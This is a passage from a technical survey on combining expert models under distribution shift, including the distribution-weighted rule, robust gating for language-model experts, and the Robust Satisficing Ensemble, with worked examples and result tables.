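| 0 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 0.8 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Equal weights beat the better expert only if the correlation between the experts' errors is below 0.25. The best weights beat it up to a correlation of 0.67, but at 0.5 the gain is only 4%. Above 0.67, it is best to ignore the weaker expert unless negative weights are allowed.

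The best weighting of experts does at least as well as the best single expert, because one option is to give that expert all the weight. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional Optimisation Perspective on Combining Models in Deep Learning*, describe choosing a single model as a limiting case of weighting. They also prove that, with a convex loss, the loss of an output-averaging ensemble is convex in the mixture of models, so a search for the weights of a fixed set of experts cannot get stuck at a poor solution. But these weights are best only for the data the developer fitted them on.

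Fitted weights are often disappointing even without an obvious shift. Economists have combined forecasts with such formulas since Bates and Granger proposed them in 1969, but *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of this research, reports that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4, a recent large forecasting competition, an equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. Fitted weights can disappoint partly because developers must estimate the errors' variances and correlations from limited data. According to the review, methods that ignore the correlations do better than methods that try to use them. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that equal weights are optimal among fixed weights if all the forecasts are equally good on average and every pair differs by the same expected amount. Experts for different domains will rarely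 be equally good on a test set from one domain.

### What shift does to the errors and the weights

A shift can add the same error to every expert. In the earlier example of two experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, new equipment might add a common error to both predictions, with a mean square of 4 and no correlation with the experts' own errors. The experts' mean squared errors then become 5 and 6.25, and the correlation of their errors rises to 0.77. The best weights now give a mean squared error of 4.82, which is 4% lower than the better expert's, compared with 18% lower before the shift. No choice of weights can remove the common error, because the weights add to one.

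A shift can also change which expert is better, which makes the old weights wrong. Suppose the developer fitted a weight of 0.74 on the first expert. Its standard deviation then rises from 1 to 2, while the second expert's stays at 1.5 and the correlation between them rises to 0.5. The old weights now give a variance of 2.91, compared with 2.31 for equal weights and 2.25 for the second expert alone. Combining could still help a little, because the new best weights would give 2.08, but finding them requires labelled data from the new distribution.

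More data from the old distribution may not solve this. *Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) builds several predictors from one trained network by randomly changing a hidden layer and then adjusting the next layer to compensate. The resulting predictors agree on the calibration data but can disagree elsewhere. If experts behave like this, any weights will fit the old data about equally well, so the developer cannot use those data to determine which expert to trust after a shift.

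Whether averaging helps also depends on the kind of shift. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) analyzes averaging the parameters of several networks, a related method that takes less compute than averaging their outputs. It distinguishes bias, the error of the typical prediction over many repeated trainings, from variance, the scatter of individual trainings around that prediction. Averaging reduces variance, which is the larger problem when the new inputs look different. It does not reduce bias, which is the larger problem when the relation between inputs and answers has changed.

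That conclusion applies to models produced by the same training procedure, which share their typical prediction and therefore their bias. Wood and colleagues prove that when the models' typical predictions differ, the combination's bias is lower than its members' average bias. Experts from different source domains may well differ in this way. The combination's bias can still be higher than the best expert's, just as the blend of 12 and 16 is worse than 12.

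### Plain ensembles on shifted data

The most common test of averaging uses deep ensembles. A developer trains the same network several times from different random starting points and averages the predicted probabilities with equal weights. This is an easy case for beating the best expert because the members are about equally good. Their average error is close to the best member's error, so even a little disagreement is enough for the ensemble to do better.

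*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compares four networks with one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on heavily corrupted versions of the test photographs. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a larger model on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Test images | Single model | Deep ensemble | Share of errors removed |
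|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 94.1% | 95.2% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, heaviest corruption | 55.8% | 57.5% | 4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 80.7% | 82.2% | 8% |
| ImageNet, average over corruption levels | 53.5% | 57.1% | 8% |
| ImageNet, heaviest corruption | 32.0% | 36.0% | 6% |

The ensembles were more accurate on every test, but they recovered little of the accuracy lost to the shift. On CIFAR-10, disagreement between the members rose almost fivefold under corruption, while the error rate rose more than sevenfold. Cross-entropy improved much more than accuracy. It fell by 36% on the ordinary images and by 34% on the corrupted ones (from 2.545 to 1.682), mainly because averaging made the system less overconfident. Its calibration was still poor, with an average gap of about 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

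Zamyatin and colleagues also tested BatchEnsemble, which uses fewer resources because its four members share nearly all their parameters. The members hardly disagreed, and accuracy on corrupted images was 54.7%, no better than a single network's. The gains can be small even with separately trained members. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) tested five-member ensembles of networks that make predictions about the nodes of a graph, such as the users of a platform. On parts of the graph where the density of connections differed from the training data, the ensembles' uncertainty estimates were little better than a single model's.

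Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether ensembles lose less accuracy under shift than single models that start out equally accurate. They compared ensembles of four with single models, 137 for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on ordinary data, as Miller and colleagues had done. The ensembles beat their own members on both kinds of data, but they fell on the same line as the single models, so an ensemble with 95% accuracy before the shift did about as well after it as a single network that also started at 95%. Mixing different network designs in one ensemble did not change this.

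A larger single network made similar improvements on the same images. When Abe and colleagues matched an ensemble of four networks with one wider network of equal quality, the gains of the two over a small network had a correlation of 0.81 on ordinary test images and 0.76 on a newly collected set. For networks like these, averaging reliably gives a better model but no extra protection against shift. However, the members all learned from the same dataset, so they made many of the same mistakes. Combining experts from different source domains can help more, but equal weights can also do more harm, because some of the experts may be very poor on any one domain.

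## Why weights that depend on the input can protect the worst case

A fixed-weight combination weights its experts the same way on every input, so it can fail even when every input has an expert that handles it perfectly. Research on multiple-source adaptation covers how weights that depend on the input can prevent this. The theory has five premises.

- There is one expert for each source domain, and each expert has an average loss of at most ε on its own domain. On other domains it may be much worse.
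- The test data are a mixture of the source domains, in proportions that nobody knows beforehand.
- The developer knows how likely each input is in each source domain.
- The domains share one labelling, which means that a given input has the same distribution of answers in all of them.
- The loss is convex, as squared error and cross-entropy are, and never exceeds some maximum M.

### Two inputs and two experts

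Suppose there are only two possible inputs, a and b, and the right answer is 0 at a and 1 at b. Domain A contains only a, and its expert always answers 0. Domain B contains only b, and its expert always answers 1. Each expert is perfect on its own domain, so ε is zero.

With a fixed weight w on expert A and 1 − w on expert B, the blend answers 1 − w at both inputs, so it is off by 1 − w at a and by w at b. On an even mixture of the domains, the average absolute error is ½(1 − w) + ½w = ½ for every w, including 1 and 0, where the blend is a single expert. The average squared error is smallest with equal weights, where it is ¼. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2009), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh recall a classification version from their 2008 work, in which every fixed weighting is wrong half the time.

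Now suppose the gate weights each expert by how likely the input is in that expert's domain. Input a never occurs in domain B, so expert A gets all the weight at a. Likewise, expert B gets all the weight at b. The error is zero at both inputs and therefore on every mixture of the two domains.

Fixed weights can do even worse with more domains. Hoffman and colleagues consider p domains, each with a single input and its own label, and experts that always assign probability 1 to their own domain's label. Any fixed weighting then has a cross-entropy of at least log p on the domain whose expert has the least weight. With ten domains that is 2.30, although every expert has zero loss on its own domain.

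### The distribution-weighted rule

Real domains overlap, so an input rarely reveals its source for certain. The distribution-weighted rule handles this by setting the gate's weights to

gₖ(x) = zₖDₖ(x) / Σⱼ zⱼDⱼ(x).

Here Dₖ(x) is the probability of input x in domain k, and the domain weights zₖ are the same for every input and add to one. If x were drawn from a mixture of the domains in proportions z, gₖ(x) would be the probability that x came from domain k. The gate is a softmax whose score for expert k is log zₖ + log Dₖ(x). (The full version adds a tiny constant to each domain's term so that the denominator is never zero.)

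For example, suppose 30% of slides at one hospital have pale staining, 10% at a second and 2% at a third. With equal domain weights, the gate gives the three experts weights of 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05 on a pale slide. If pale slides were equally common everywhere, staining would carry no information about the source, and each expert would get a weight of one third. As Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang note in *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems* (2017), the rule reduces to a fixed weighting when the domains have the same input distribution.

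### One combination for every mixture

By the main theorem, for any small tolerance δ, there are domain weights that keep the combination's loss at or below ε + δ on every mixture of the source domains. Mansour and colleagues proved this in 2008 for problems with one right answer per input, and Hoffman and colleagues extended it to problems where the answer to a given input can vary by chance. The proof has two steps.

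In the first step, we assume the test data mix the domains in exactly the proportions z. Since the loss is convex, the combination's loss at x is at most the weighted average of the experts' losses there. To bound the loss over the whole mixture, we multiply this average by the frequency of x, which is Σⱼ zⱼDⱼ(x), and sum over all inputs. Multiplying cancels the denominator of the rule, so expert k's loss at x is weighted by zₖDₖ(x), the frequency with which domain k supplies that input. The combination's loss is therefore at most the average, weighted by z, of the experts' losses on their own domains, which is at most ε. A developer who knows the proportions can use them as the domain weights.

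The second step deals with unknown proportions. A predictor's loss on a mixture is the average of its losses on the domains, weighted by their shares. If its loss is the same on every domain, it is the same on every mixture. The first step showed that the loss is at most ε on the mixture with proportions z, so in that case it is at most ε on every mixture.

We still need to show that some domain weights equalise the losses. Any set of domain weights can be adjusted by multiplying each weight by the combination's loss on that domain, then rescaling the weights to add to one. This shifts weight towards domains where the combination does badly. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result about continuous functions, implies that the adjustment leaves at least one set of weights unchanged. In such a set, the loss on every domain with positive weight must equal the weighted average loss. The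 full proof adds a small constant to keep every weight above zero, with the exception that a domain whose weight is nearly zero may have a loss well below the average, though never noticeably above it.

An extension of the two-point example shows the effect. Domain A now consists of 90% a and 10% b, and domain B of 40% a and 60% b, with the same right answers and experts as before. Expert A has a squared loss of 0.1 on domain A, and expert B has a squared loss of 0.4 on domain B, so ε is 0.4.

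| System | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.100 | 0.600 |
| Expert B | 0.900 | 0.400 |
| Equal fixed weights | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Distribution-weighted, z = 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Distribution-weighted, z = 0.62 and 0.38 | 0.046 | 0.046 |
| Distribution-weighted, z = 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.100 |

Among fixed weights, equal weights have the lowest worst-case loss here. Every distribution-weighted version does better than equal weights on both domains, and the one with domain weights of 0.62 and 0.38 has a loss of 0.046 on every possible mixture of the two domains. This is far below the 0.4 in the theorem, because each expert makes its mistakes on inputs where the gate favours the other expert.

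The equalising weights are not the best for every test set. If more than about 72% of the test data come from domain A, the weights 0.8 and 0.2 have a lower loss. The theorem is therefore about keeping the loss steady across mixtures, and it doesn't guarantee the lowest possible loss on any particular one.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the combination will match the hindsight-best expert, because ε must be at least as large as the worst specialist's loss on its own data. If one hospital's expert has a loss of 0.01 on its own slides and another's has a loss of 0.50, the combination could have a loss of 0.50 at both hospitals and still satisfy the theorem. But the best fixed expert's loss on other hospitals' slides is guaranteed only to be at most the maximum M.

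### Finding the weights

The proof shows that suitable domain weights exist but gives no practical way to find them. Hoffman and colleagues note that the 2008 experiments used the true mixing proportions instead, which a developer would not know. They search for the weights by minimising the largest gap between the loss on any one domain and the average loss. Their algorithm can get stuck at a poor solution, but this is easy to detect because the best solution has a gap of about zero.

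Mansour and colleagues also analyse two rules that need no search. One uses equal domain weights, and the other uses hard routing, sending each input to the expert whose domain makes that input most likely. On any mixture of the source domains, the loss of either rule is at most the sum of the experts' losses on their own domains. With three hospitals and a loss of 0.05 for each expert on its own hospital, that bound is 0.15, compared with 0.05 for the best domain weights.

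### When a premise fails

Developers almost never know the probabilities Dₖ(x) and must estimate them. The theorem still holds, but with a larger ε that grows with the divergence between each estimated distribution and the true one. Hoffman and colleagues argue that rough estimates are often enough, because the gate depends only on the relative importance of the domains. They used counts of word pairs for text and a standard smoothing method on a network's internal features for images. Each data owner can make such an estimate without sharing any records. But an estimate can be badly wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and the gate then sends those inputs to the wrong experts.

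The damage is greater when domains label the same input differently. Suppose the right answer for an input is 0 in domain A and 1 in domain B. Any single answer is then off by at least ½ in one of the domains, and a gate that sees only the input cannot prevent this. Hoffman and colleagues' bound for this situation replaces ε with a quantity that grows as the domains' answers diverge from those in the test data. The hypothetical sepsis model described earlier has this problem, because the second hospital's monitors record the same patient differently.

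For experts that output probabilities, Hoffman and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that appears not to need shared labelling, using weights that depend on the candidate answer as well as the input. In the example, however, this rule assigns probability 1 to both answers, 0 and 1. Rescaling these to sum to one gives each answer probability ½, so the cross-entropy is log 2, which is no better than with fixed weights.

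The test data may also lie outside the family of mixtures. Mansour and colleagues measure the distance with the Rényi divergence, which compares how common each input is in two distributions. Their bound, which Hoffman and colleagues extend, is

loss on the test data ≤ [d × (ε + δ)]^((α−1)/α) × M^(1/α).

The factor d depends on the divergence between the test data and the nearest mixture of source domains, and is 1 if the test data are such a mixture. The parameter α, which can be any number above 1, determines how d weighs unusual inputs. As α grows without limit, d becomes the largest ratio between an input's frequency in the test data and its frequency in the mixture, and the bound becomes d × (ε + δ). If no input is more than three times as common in the test data as in the mixture, the loss can at most triple, apart from the small δ. With α = 2, d is the average of that ratio over the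 test data. For ε = 0.01, M = 1 and d = 2, the bound is about 0.14.

Mansour and colleagues show that the bound is nearly tight. If a predictor is wrong on 1% of inputs and a shift makes exactly those inputs ten times as common, the average ratio is still below 2, but the error rate rises to 10%. If the test data contain inputs that never occur in any source domain, the ratio is infinite and there is no bound. The theory covers new mixtures of known domains and moderate departures from them, but not a domain unlike anything the experts have seen.

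### Experiments from 2018

Hoffman and colleagues tested the rule on handwritten digits, house numbers from street photographs, product reviews and pictures of office objects. For the digits, they trained one small network on each of three datasets and chose the domain weights with 200 labelled examples per dataset. These are the percentages of correct answers.

| System | House numbers | MNIST digits | USPS digits | All merged |
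|---|---|---|---|---|
| House-number expert | 92.3 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 84.2 |
| MNIST expert | 15.7 | 99.2 | 79.7 | 41.0 |
| USPS expert | 16.7 | 62.3 | 96.6 | 32.9 |
| Equal fixed weights | 75.7 | 91.3 | 92.2 | 80.7 |
| Distribution-weighted rule | 91.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| One network trained on all the data | 90.9 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 93.3 |

On each separate dataset, the rule was 0.4 to 1.0 points behind the expert trained on that dataset. On the merged data, it was 9.4 points ahead of the best expert. The rule's lowest score was 91.4%, while the house-number expert's was 65.6%. The rule was about as accurate as a network that had access to all the data at once.

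The review experiment predicted customers' ratings for four types of product. The rule's mean squared error on the merged test set was 1.61, compared with 1.74 for equal weights and 1.91 for the best expert. The rule beat every expert on two of the three sets of office pictures, but so did equal weights, so ordinary averaging probably explains most of that gain. In all these tests, the test data came from the source domains, the case the theorem covers.

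### Language models as experts

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) extends the theory to models that generate text. Each expert is a frozen language model trained on one domain. Its loss on that domain, εₖ, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of the domain's texts and the distribution the model defines. The gate takes a whole text x as input and sets weights gₖ(x). The mixture then gives x the probability Σₖ gₖ(x)πₖ(x), where πₖ(x) is the probability expert k gives it.

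A generative model's probabilities over all possible texts must add to one, a constraint that classifiers lack. If two domains have no texts in common and a gate gives each expert full weight on its own domain's texts, the total probability would be 2, so this gate is not allowed. The same kind of gate worked in the two-point example because the experts there only had to predict the answer, not the input.

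Cortes and colleagues formulate the problem as a game in which one player chooses the gate to minimise the loss and an adversary chooses the mixture of domains to maximise it. The adversary can always maximise the loss by choosing a single domain, because the divergence is convex in the mixture proportions. During training, the adversary repeatedly raises the weight of domains where the gate's loss is high, much like the adjustment in the 2008 proof. A further term penalises the gate when the total probability drifts away from one. The convergence proof doesn't cover neural-network gates, though training was stable in the experiments.

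If the developer can rule out some mixtures, the adversary has fewer options, so the worst case can improve. Cortes and colleagues give the example of two experts with losses of 0.01 and 0.5. If the harder domain never supplies more than 5% of the test data, the gate can largely ignore that domain.

### Comparing the bounds on the same mixture

For domains that share no texts, the loss of a fixed-weight mixture is easy to calculate. On texts from domain k, only expert k gives any probability, and its weight wₖ scales that probability down. The loss on the domain is therefore εₖ − log wₖ. To make the worst domain as good as possible, the developer has to equalise these losses, which gives

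lowest worst-case loss for fixed weights = log Σₖ e^εₖ.

For two domains with εₖ = 0.1 each, this is 0.79. Cortes and colleagues prove that the robust gate's loss on a mixture with proportions λ is at most

log Σₖ e^εₖ − overlap − diversity(λ).

The overlap term measures how uncertain one would be about which expert wrote a given text. It is zero if the domains share no texts and largest if the experts are identical. The diversity term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average divergence of each domain from the mixture. It reaches its maximum, log p for p domains, when the domains share no texts and appear in equal proportions. It is zero when all the test data come from a single domain.

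Cortes and colleagues argue that diversity cancels the loss added by combining the experts, so the gate's worst-case loss is at most the largest εₖ. That holds for a balanced mixture, but when the domains are evaluated separately, the worst case is a single domain. A fair comparison must use the same mixture for both systems. The figures below are for the two domains with losses of 0.1.

| Share of test texts from one domain | Diversity term | Bound for the robust gate | Actual loss of equal fixed weights |
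|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The last two columns are identical because the proof gets its bound by comparing the robust gate with a fixed-weight mixture. The proof shows that the gate does at least as well as fixed weights in the worst case, but not that it does better.

A real gate might do better than its bound, but only slightly in this example. Cortes and colleagues use the fact that, for any model whose probabilities add to one, the average loss over the domains equals the loss on the mixture plus the diversity term. Since the loss on the mixture cannot be negative, the average loss over two separate domains in equal proportions is at least log 2, or 0.69, so at least one domain must have a loss of 0.69 or more. A gate can therefore improve on the worst-domain bound of 0.79 by at most 0.10, which is the experts'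 own error. The paper presents the diversity term as a penalty on a single model trained on all the data, but the lower limit of 0.69 applies to gated models as well.

### Why fixed weights on whole texts adapt

Fixed weights do so well here because, on whole texts, they already act like a gate. Suppose a fixed-weight mixture has produced the words h so far. Its probability for the next word is an average of the experts' probabilities with the weights

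wₖπₖ(h) / Σⱼ wⱼπⱼ(h).

This is the distribution-weighted rule, with each expert's probability for the earlier words in place of Dₖ(x). An expert trained on program code quickly gains weight as a text turns out to be code. (Averaging the experts' next-word probabilities with the same weights at every word would be a different system, without this ability to adapt.)

Not knowing the domain also adds little loss per token on long texts. With equal weights on three experts, the mixture gives every text at least a third of the probability that the best expert for that text gives it, so its loss on the text is at most log 3, or about 1.10, above that expert's. Over 128 tokens, that is less than 0.009 per token.

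### Experiments with the robust gate

Cortes and colleagues first used artificial sequences of ten numbers from 0 to 99. In one domain each number is one higher than the last, and in the other it is one lower. They compared a gate over two small experts with single models trained on equal amounts of both domains. For each test mixture, they also trained "oracle" models from scratch on exactly that mixture.

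The gate had a lower loss than the models trained on equal amounts on every test mixture. It also beat the oracle models when each domain supplied between 30% and 70% of the test data. When nearly all the data came from one domain, the oracle models had a lower loss because they could specialise in it. Cortes and colleagues attribute the gate's advantage to the contradiction between the two rules. But two consecutive numbers are enough to reveal the direction, so a larger single model with more training could probably learn both rules.

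The gate reads a whole sequence before setting its weights, which a model cannot do while generating the sequence. Cortes and colleagues therefore used 5,000 sequences to train a router that imitates the gate but sees only the earlier numbers. The router's loss was nearly the same as the gate's.

They then trained experts of about 6.5 million parameters each on Wikipedia, code and educational web pages. The gate had about 290,000 parameters. The comparison models, a single network and a standard layer-level mixture of experts, were about the same size as the whole gated system. The table shows the average loss per token, with standard deviations over five runs that varied either the random starting point or the data.

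| Model | Varying the starting point | Varying the data |
|---|---|---|
| Robust gate | 4.994 ± 0.013 | 5.087 ± 0.141 |
| Standard mixture of experts | 5.080 ± 0.009 | 5.245 ± 0.269 |
| Single network | 5.133 ± 0.010 | 5.306 ± 0.257 |
| Wikipedia expert | 5.122 ± 0.005 | 5.118 ± 0.011 |
| Code expert | 4.722 ± 0.045 | 5.267 ± 0.788 |
| Web-page expert | 5.623 ± 0.004 | 5.623 ± 0.006 |

The gate did better than both comparison models. It is less clear whether it beat its best expert, because Cortes and colleagues don't state clearly which test data they used for the individual experts. If they tested all three on the merged data, the code expert beat the gate in the runs that varied the starting point. If they tested each expert on its own domain, the gate's loss on the merged data was lower than the experts' average loss of 5.16. The gate's results also varied much less across different data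 than the code expert's, but more than those of the other two experts.

Cortes and colleagues also tested the gate and the single network on seven mixtures in which each domain supplied between a sixth and a half of the texts. The gate had a lower loss on all seven, by 0.10 to 0.18. They describe it as more robust to shift, but it was hardly steadier, with a gap of 0.30 between its best and worst results, compared with 0.32 for the single network.

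Part of the variation probably isn't due to the proportions. The six unbalanced mixtures form three pairs whose proportions average out to equal shares, so each pair's average loss should match the loss on the balanced mixture. It did for one pair, but for the other two it was 0.13 to 0.16 higher with both models, which suggests that some of the test texts were harder.

In a larger test, a gate with about 2.5 million parameters combined three experts of about 1.6 billion each. The mixture's loss was 4.734 per token, compared with 4.829 for a single network of 4.9 billion parameters. Even the lower loss corresponds to a typical probability of under 1% for the correct token, so these models were far from fully trained, and the gap might change with more training.

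None of these experiments compared the gate with equal fixed weights on whole texts. That baseline needs no training and would have been within 0.009 per token of the best expert on every text in the small-scale test, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the trained gate and how much from keeping separate experts.

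## How the choice of weights trades peak accuracy for stability

The distribution-weighted rule and the robust gate both protect the domain where a system does worst. A developer might care more about accuracy on data like the training data, or about the total number of mistakes in the year after release. These aims can lead to different weights for the same experts, and the weights that do best on familiar data often do not hold up best after a shift.

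Suppose there are two experts and only one possible shift. The reference data are the labelled data the developer uses to choose the weights.

| | Loss on reference data | Loss after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Peak expert | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Stable expert | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Equal mix | at most 0.14 | at most 0.31 |

The last row is the average of the two experts' losses. If the loss is convex, the mix's loss can't exceed this average. The calculations below ignore any gain from disagreement between the experts, so a lower loss in one column always means a higher loss in the other. The peak expert is then the better choice if less than about 31% of the test data come from the shifted distribution.

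### Average loss and worst-case loss

Write w for the weights, q₀ for the reference distribution, and R(w, q) for the combination's loss on data from a distribution q. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the weights with the lowest average loss on the reference data:

minimise R(w, q₀).

In the example, this gives the peak expert all the weight. It loses no accuracy on the reference data, but it offers no protection on other distributions because none of them appear in the formula.

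Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) looks at a whole set of distributions around q₀ and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

minimise the largest R(w, q) over all q with Δ(q, q₀) ≤ ρ.

Here Δ measures the distance between two distributions, and the developer chooses the radius ρ. Suppose the shifted distribution in the example is at distance 1. With a radius of 1 or more, the worst loss is 0.40 for the peak expert and 0.22 for the stable one, so the stable expert gets all the weight. The system's loss is then 0.08 higher than the peak expert's on the reference data and 0.18 lower after the shift. With a radius of 0.9, the set excludes the shifted distribution, and the peak expert gets all the weight again. The result therefore depends on a guess about how far the data will move. If the radius is too large, the system gives up accuracy to guard against shifts that never happen.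 The robust gate of Cortes and colleagues has the same kind of objective, but its weights depend on the input.

### Fragility

Long, Sim and Zhou proposed an alternative in 2023 called robust satisficing. The developer chooses a target loss τ instead of a radius and then makes the loss rise as slowly as possible as the data move away from the reference. Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026), in *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, apply this to combining frozen models. They define the fragility of the weights w as

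κ(w) = the smallest κ ≥ 0 such that R(w, q) ≤ τ + κ × Δ(q, q₀) for every q.

Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin (2023), in *Robust Bayesian Satisficing*, showed that fragility equals the largest value of (R(w, q) − τ) / Δ(q, q₀), the excess over the target per unit of distance. With a target of 0.20, the peak expert's fragility is (0.40 − 0.20) / 1 = 0.20 and the stable expert's is 0.02. The equal mix has a fragility of at most 0.11.

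If a combination misses the target on the reference data, its fragility is infinite, because the distance there is zero and no slope can bring it within the target. The target therefore sets how much accuracy on familiar data the combination must keep. With a target of 0.15, the stable expert alone no longer meets it, and the peak expert needs a weight of at least 0.375.

| Objective | Weight on the peak expert | Reference loss | Loss after the shift |
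|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average loss | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Lowest fragility, target 0.15 | 0.375 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Lowest fragility, target 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Lowest worst-case loss, radius 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A target can also be too loose. At 0.40, every weighting has a fragility of zero, so the objective cannot distinguish between them.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares how the two robust methods limit the loss on new data. In robust satisficing, fragility multiplies the distance between the old and new data. A looser target makes each unit of distance less harmful but adds a penalty that applies even without a shift. In DRO, the multiplier stays the same, but only the part of the shift outside the chosen set adds to the bound. In the simulations of *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024), the satisficing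 method did about as well as the baseline under small shifts, or slightly worse if the target was loose, and almost always did better under large shifts.

### The Robust Satisficing Ensemble

The Robust Satisficing Ensemble (RSE) of Cetinkaya and colleagues gives each expert one weight for all inputs. It has no gate, so any difference in stability between two versions built from the same experts comes from how the developer chose the weights.

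The method guards against shifts in label frequencies. It measures the distance between two sets of label frequencies with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it measures loss with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). Let rⱼ be the combination's average loss on class j. For a given κ, the most damaging label distribution gives class j a frequency proportional to q₀ⱼ × e^(rⱼ/κ), so classes with a high loss become more common. The fragility is the κ that solves

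τ = κ × log Σⱼ q₀ⱼ e^(rⱼ/κ).

For example, suppose two classes are equally common and the combination has a loss of 0.2 on one and 0.6 on the other, for an average of 0.4. With a target of 0.448, the fragility is 0.4, and the most damaging distribution has 73% of its examples in the harder class. If all the data comes from the harder class, the distance is log 2, or 0.69, so the bound is 0.448 + 0.4 × 0.69 = 0.73, compared with an actual loss of 0.6.

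To find the weights, the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Compute the loss on each class with the current weights.
2. Calculate the fragility from these losses, using the first eight terms of a series.
3. Work out the most damaging label distribution.
4. Choose the weights that minimise the Brier score on that distribution, with a penalty for moving far from the current weights.

The procedure stops when the weights barely change between rounds. Cetinkaya and colleagues prove that, with the exact fragility and a large enough penalty, the fragility never rises from one round to the next. They also prove that the weights approach points where, to a first approximation, no small change would lower it. Because the Brier score is a quadratic function of the weights, each round uses only stored averages of the experts' predictions, however large the dataset. Finding the weights for eight models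 on the news data described below took 1.41 seconds, compared with 4.67 seconds for DRO.

The tests combined eight language models with about 4 to 24 billion parameters each. SST-5 is a set of film reviews in five classes from very negative to very positive, and TREC is a set of questions in six categories. Cetinkaya and colleagues took the class on which the eight models did worst on average and made it more and more common in the test data until it was the only class left. The table shows accuracy at the two extremes, averaged over 20 random splits of the data.

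| System | SST-5, no shift | SST-5, hardest class only | TREC, no shift | TREC, hardest class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 48.0 | 36.3 | 77.6 | 72.0 |
| DRO weights | 50.0 | 32.5 | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| Average-loss weights (ERM) | 52.9 | 28.3 | 78.5 | 67.1 |
| Equal weights | 52.1 | 25.1 | 77.6 | 61.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 48.8 | 35.2 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B alone | 52.9 | 26.9 | 76.5 | 68.3 |
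| Phi-4 alone | 51.3 | 16.3 | 77.2 | 67.2 |

Under the heaviest shift, RSE beat all the other combinations and all eight experts on both datasets.

### Did it sacrifice any peak accuracy?

On TREC, the weights that made RSE more stable also lowered its accuracy before the shift. The same eight models with average-loss weights scored 78.5% there, 0.9 points more than RSE. Cetinkaya and colleagues say that RSE outperformed the individual models over the whole range of shifts, and their figures confirm this at all eleven levels they tested, including no shift. But that comparison doesn't measure the effect of the weights, because it compares RSE with single models instead of another weighting of the same models.

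RSE gave up more accuracy on SST-5. Before the shift, it was 4.9 points behind the average-loss weights and behind six of its eight experts. GPT-OSS-20B also narrowly beat it at the three mildest levels, and RSE led that expert by at most 1.1 points at the others. The comparison with the best single model in the paper (40.3% against 39.9%) doesn't show this because it averages over all the levels, most of which are severe.

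Each test set mixes ordinary data with extra examples of the hardest class, so accuracy changes roughly linearly with the share of extra examples. By linear interpolation, RSE overtakes the average-loss weights when the extra examples make up about 38% of the test data on SST-5 and about 16% on TREC. A developer who expects milder shifts would do better with the average-loss weights.

RSE was also less steady than its steadiest expert. On TREC, GPT-OSS-20B stayed between 70.0% and 70.7% at every level, while RSE fell by 5.6 points. Even so, RSE's worst result was higher than GPT-OSS-20B's best.

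How much accuracy RSE gives up depends mainly on its target loss. Cetinkaya and colleagues set the target between the ERM weights' average loss and their loss on their worst class. For SST-5 they went 70% of the way to the worst-class loss, about as far as their calculations remained stable. Looser targets lowered accuracy before the shift and raised it under severe shift. One baseline, the method of *On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024), also minimises fragility, but Cetinkaya and colleagues gave it a target only 10% above the ERM loss. It scored 52.8% on SST-5 before the shift and 28.8% on the hardest class, almost the same as ERM. Much of RSE's lead over that baseline probably comes from its looser target. The comparison also favours RSE because its target differed between datasets, while the other methods' settings stayed fixed.

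The shifts on SST-5 and TREC were exactly the kind the method guards against, whereas two other datasets have natural shifts. In CivilComments, from the WILDS collection of Koh and colleagues, a system classifies online comments as toxic or not. The worst-group score is the lowest of its accuracies on comments mentioning each of eight demographic groups. In HuffPost, the system sorts news headlines into categories, with weights fitted on headlines from 2012–2015 and tested on those from 2016–2018. The last row shows the best expert in each column, which is not always the same model.

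| System | CivilComments | Worst group | HuffPost | Worst year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSE | 72.1 | 59.7 | 78.8 | 77.2 |
| DRO weights | 70.6 | 57.7 | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Average-loss weights (ERM) | 70.1 | 56.8 | 78.1 | 76.8 |
| Best expert | 71.6 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 76.9 |

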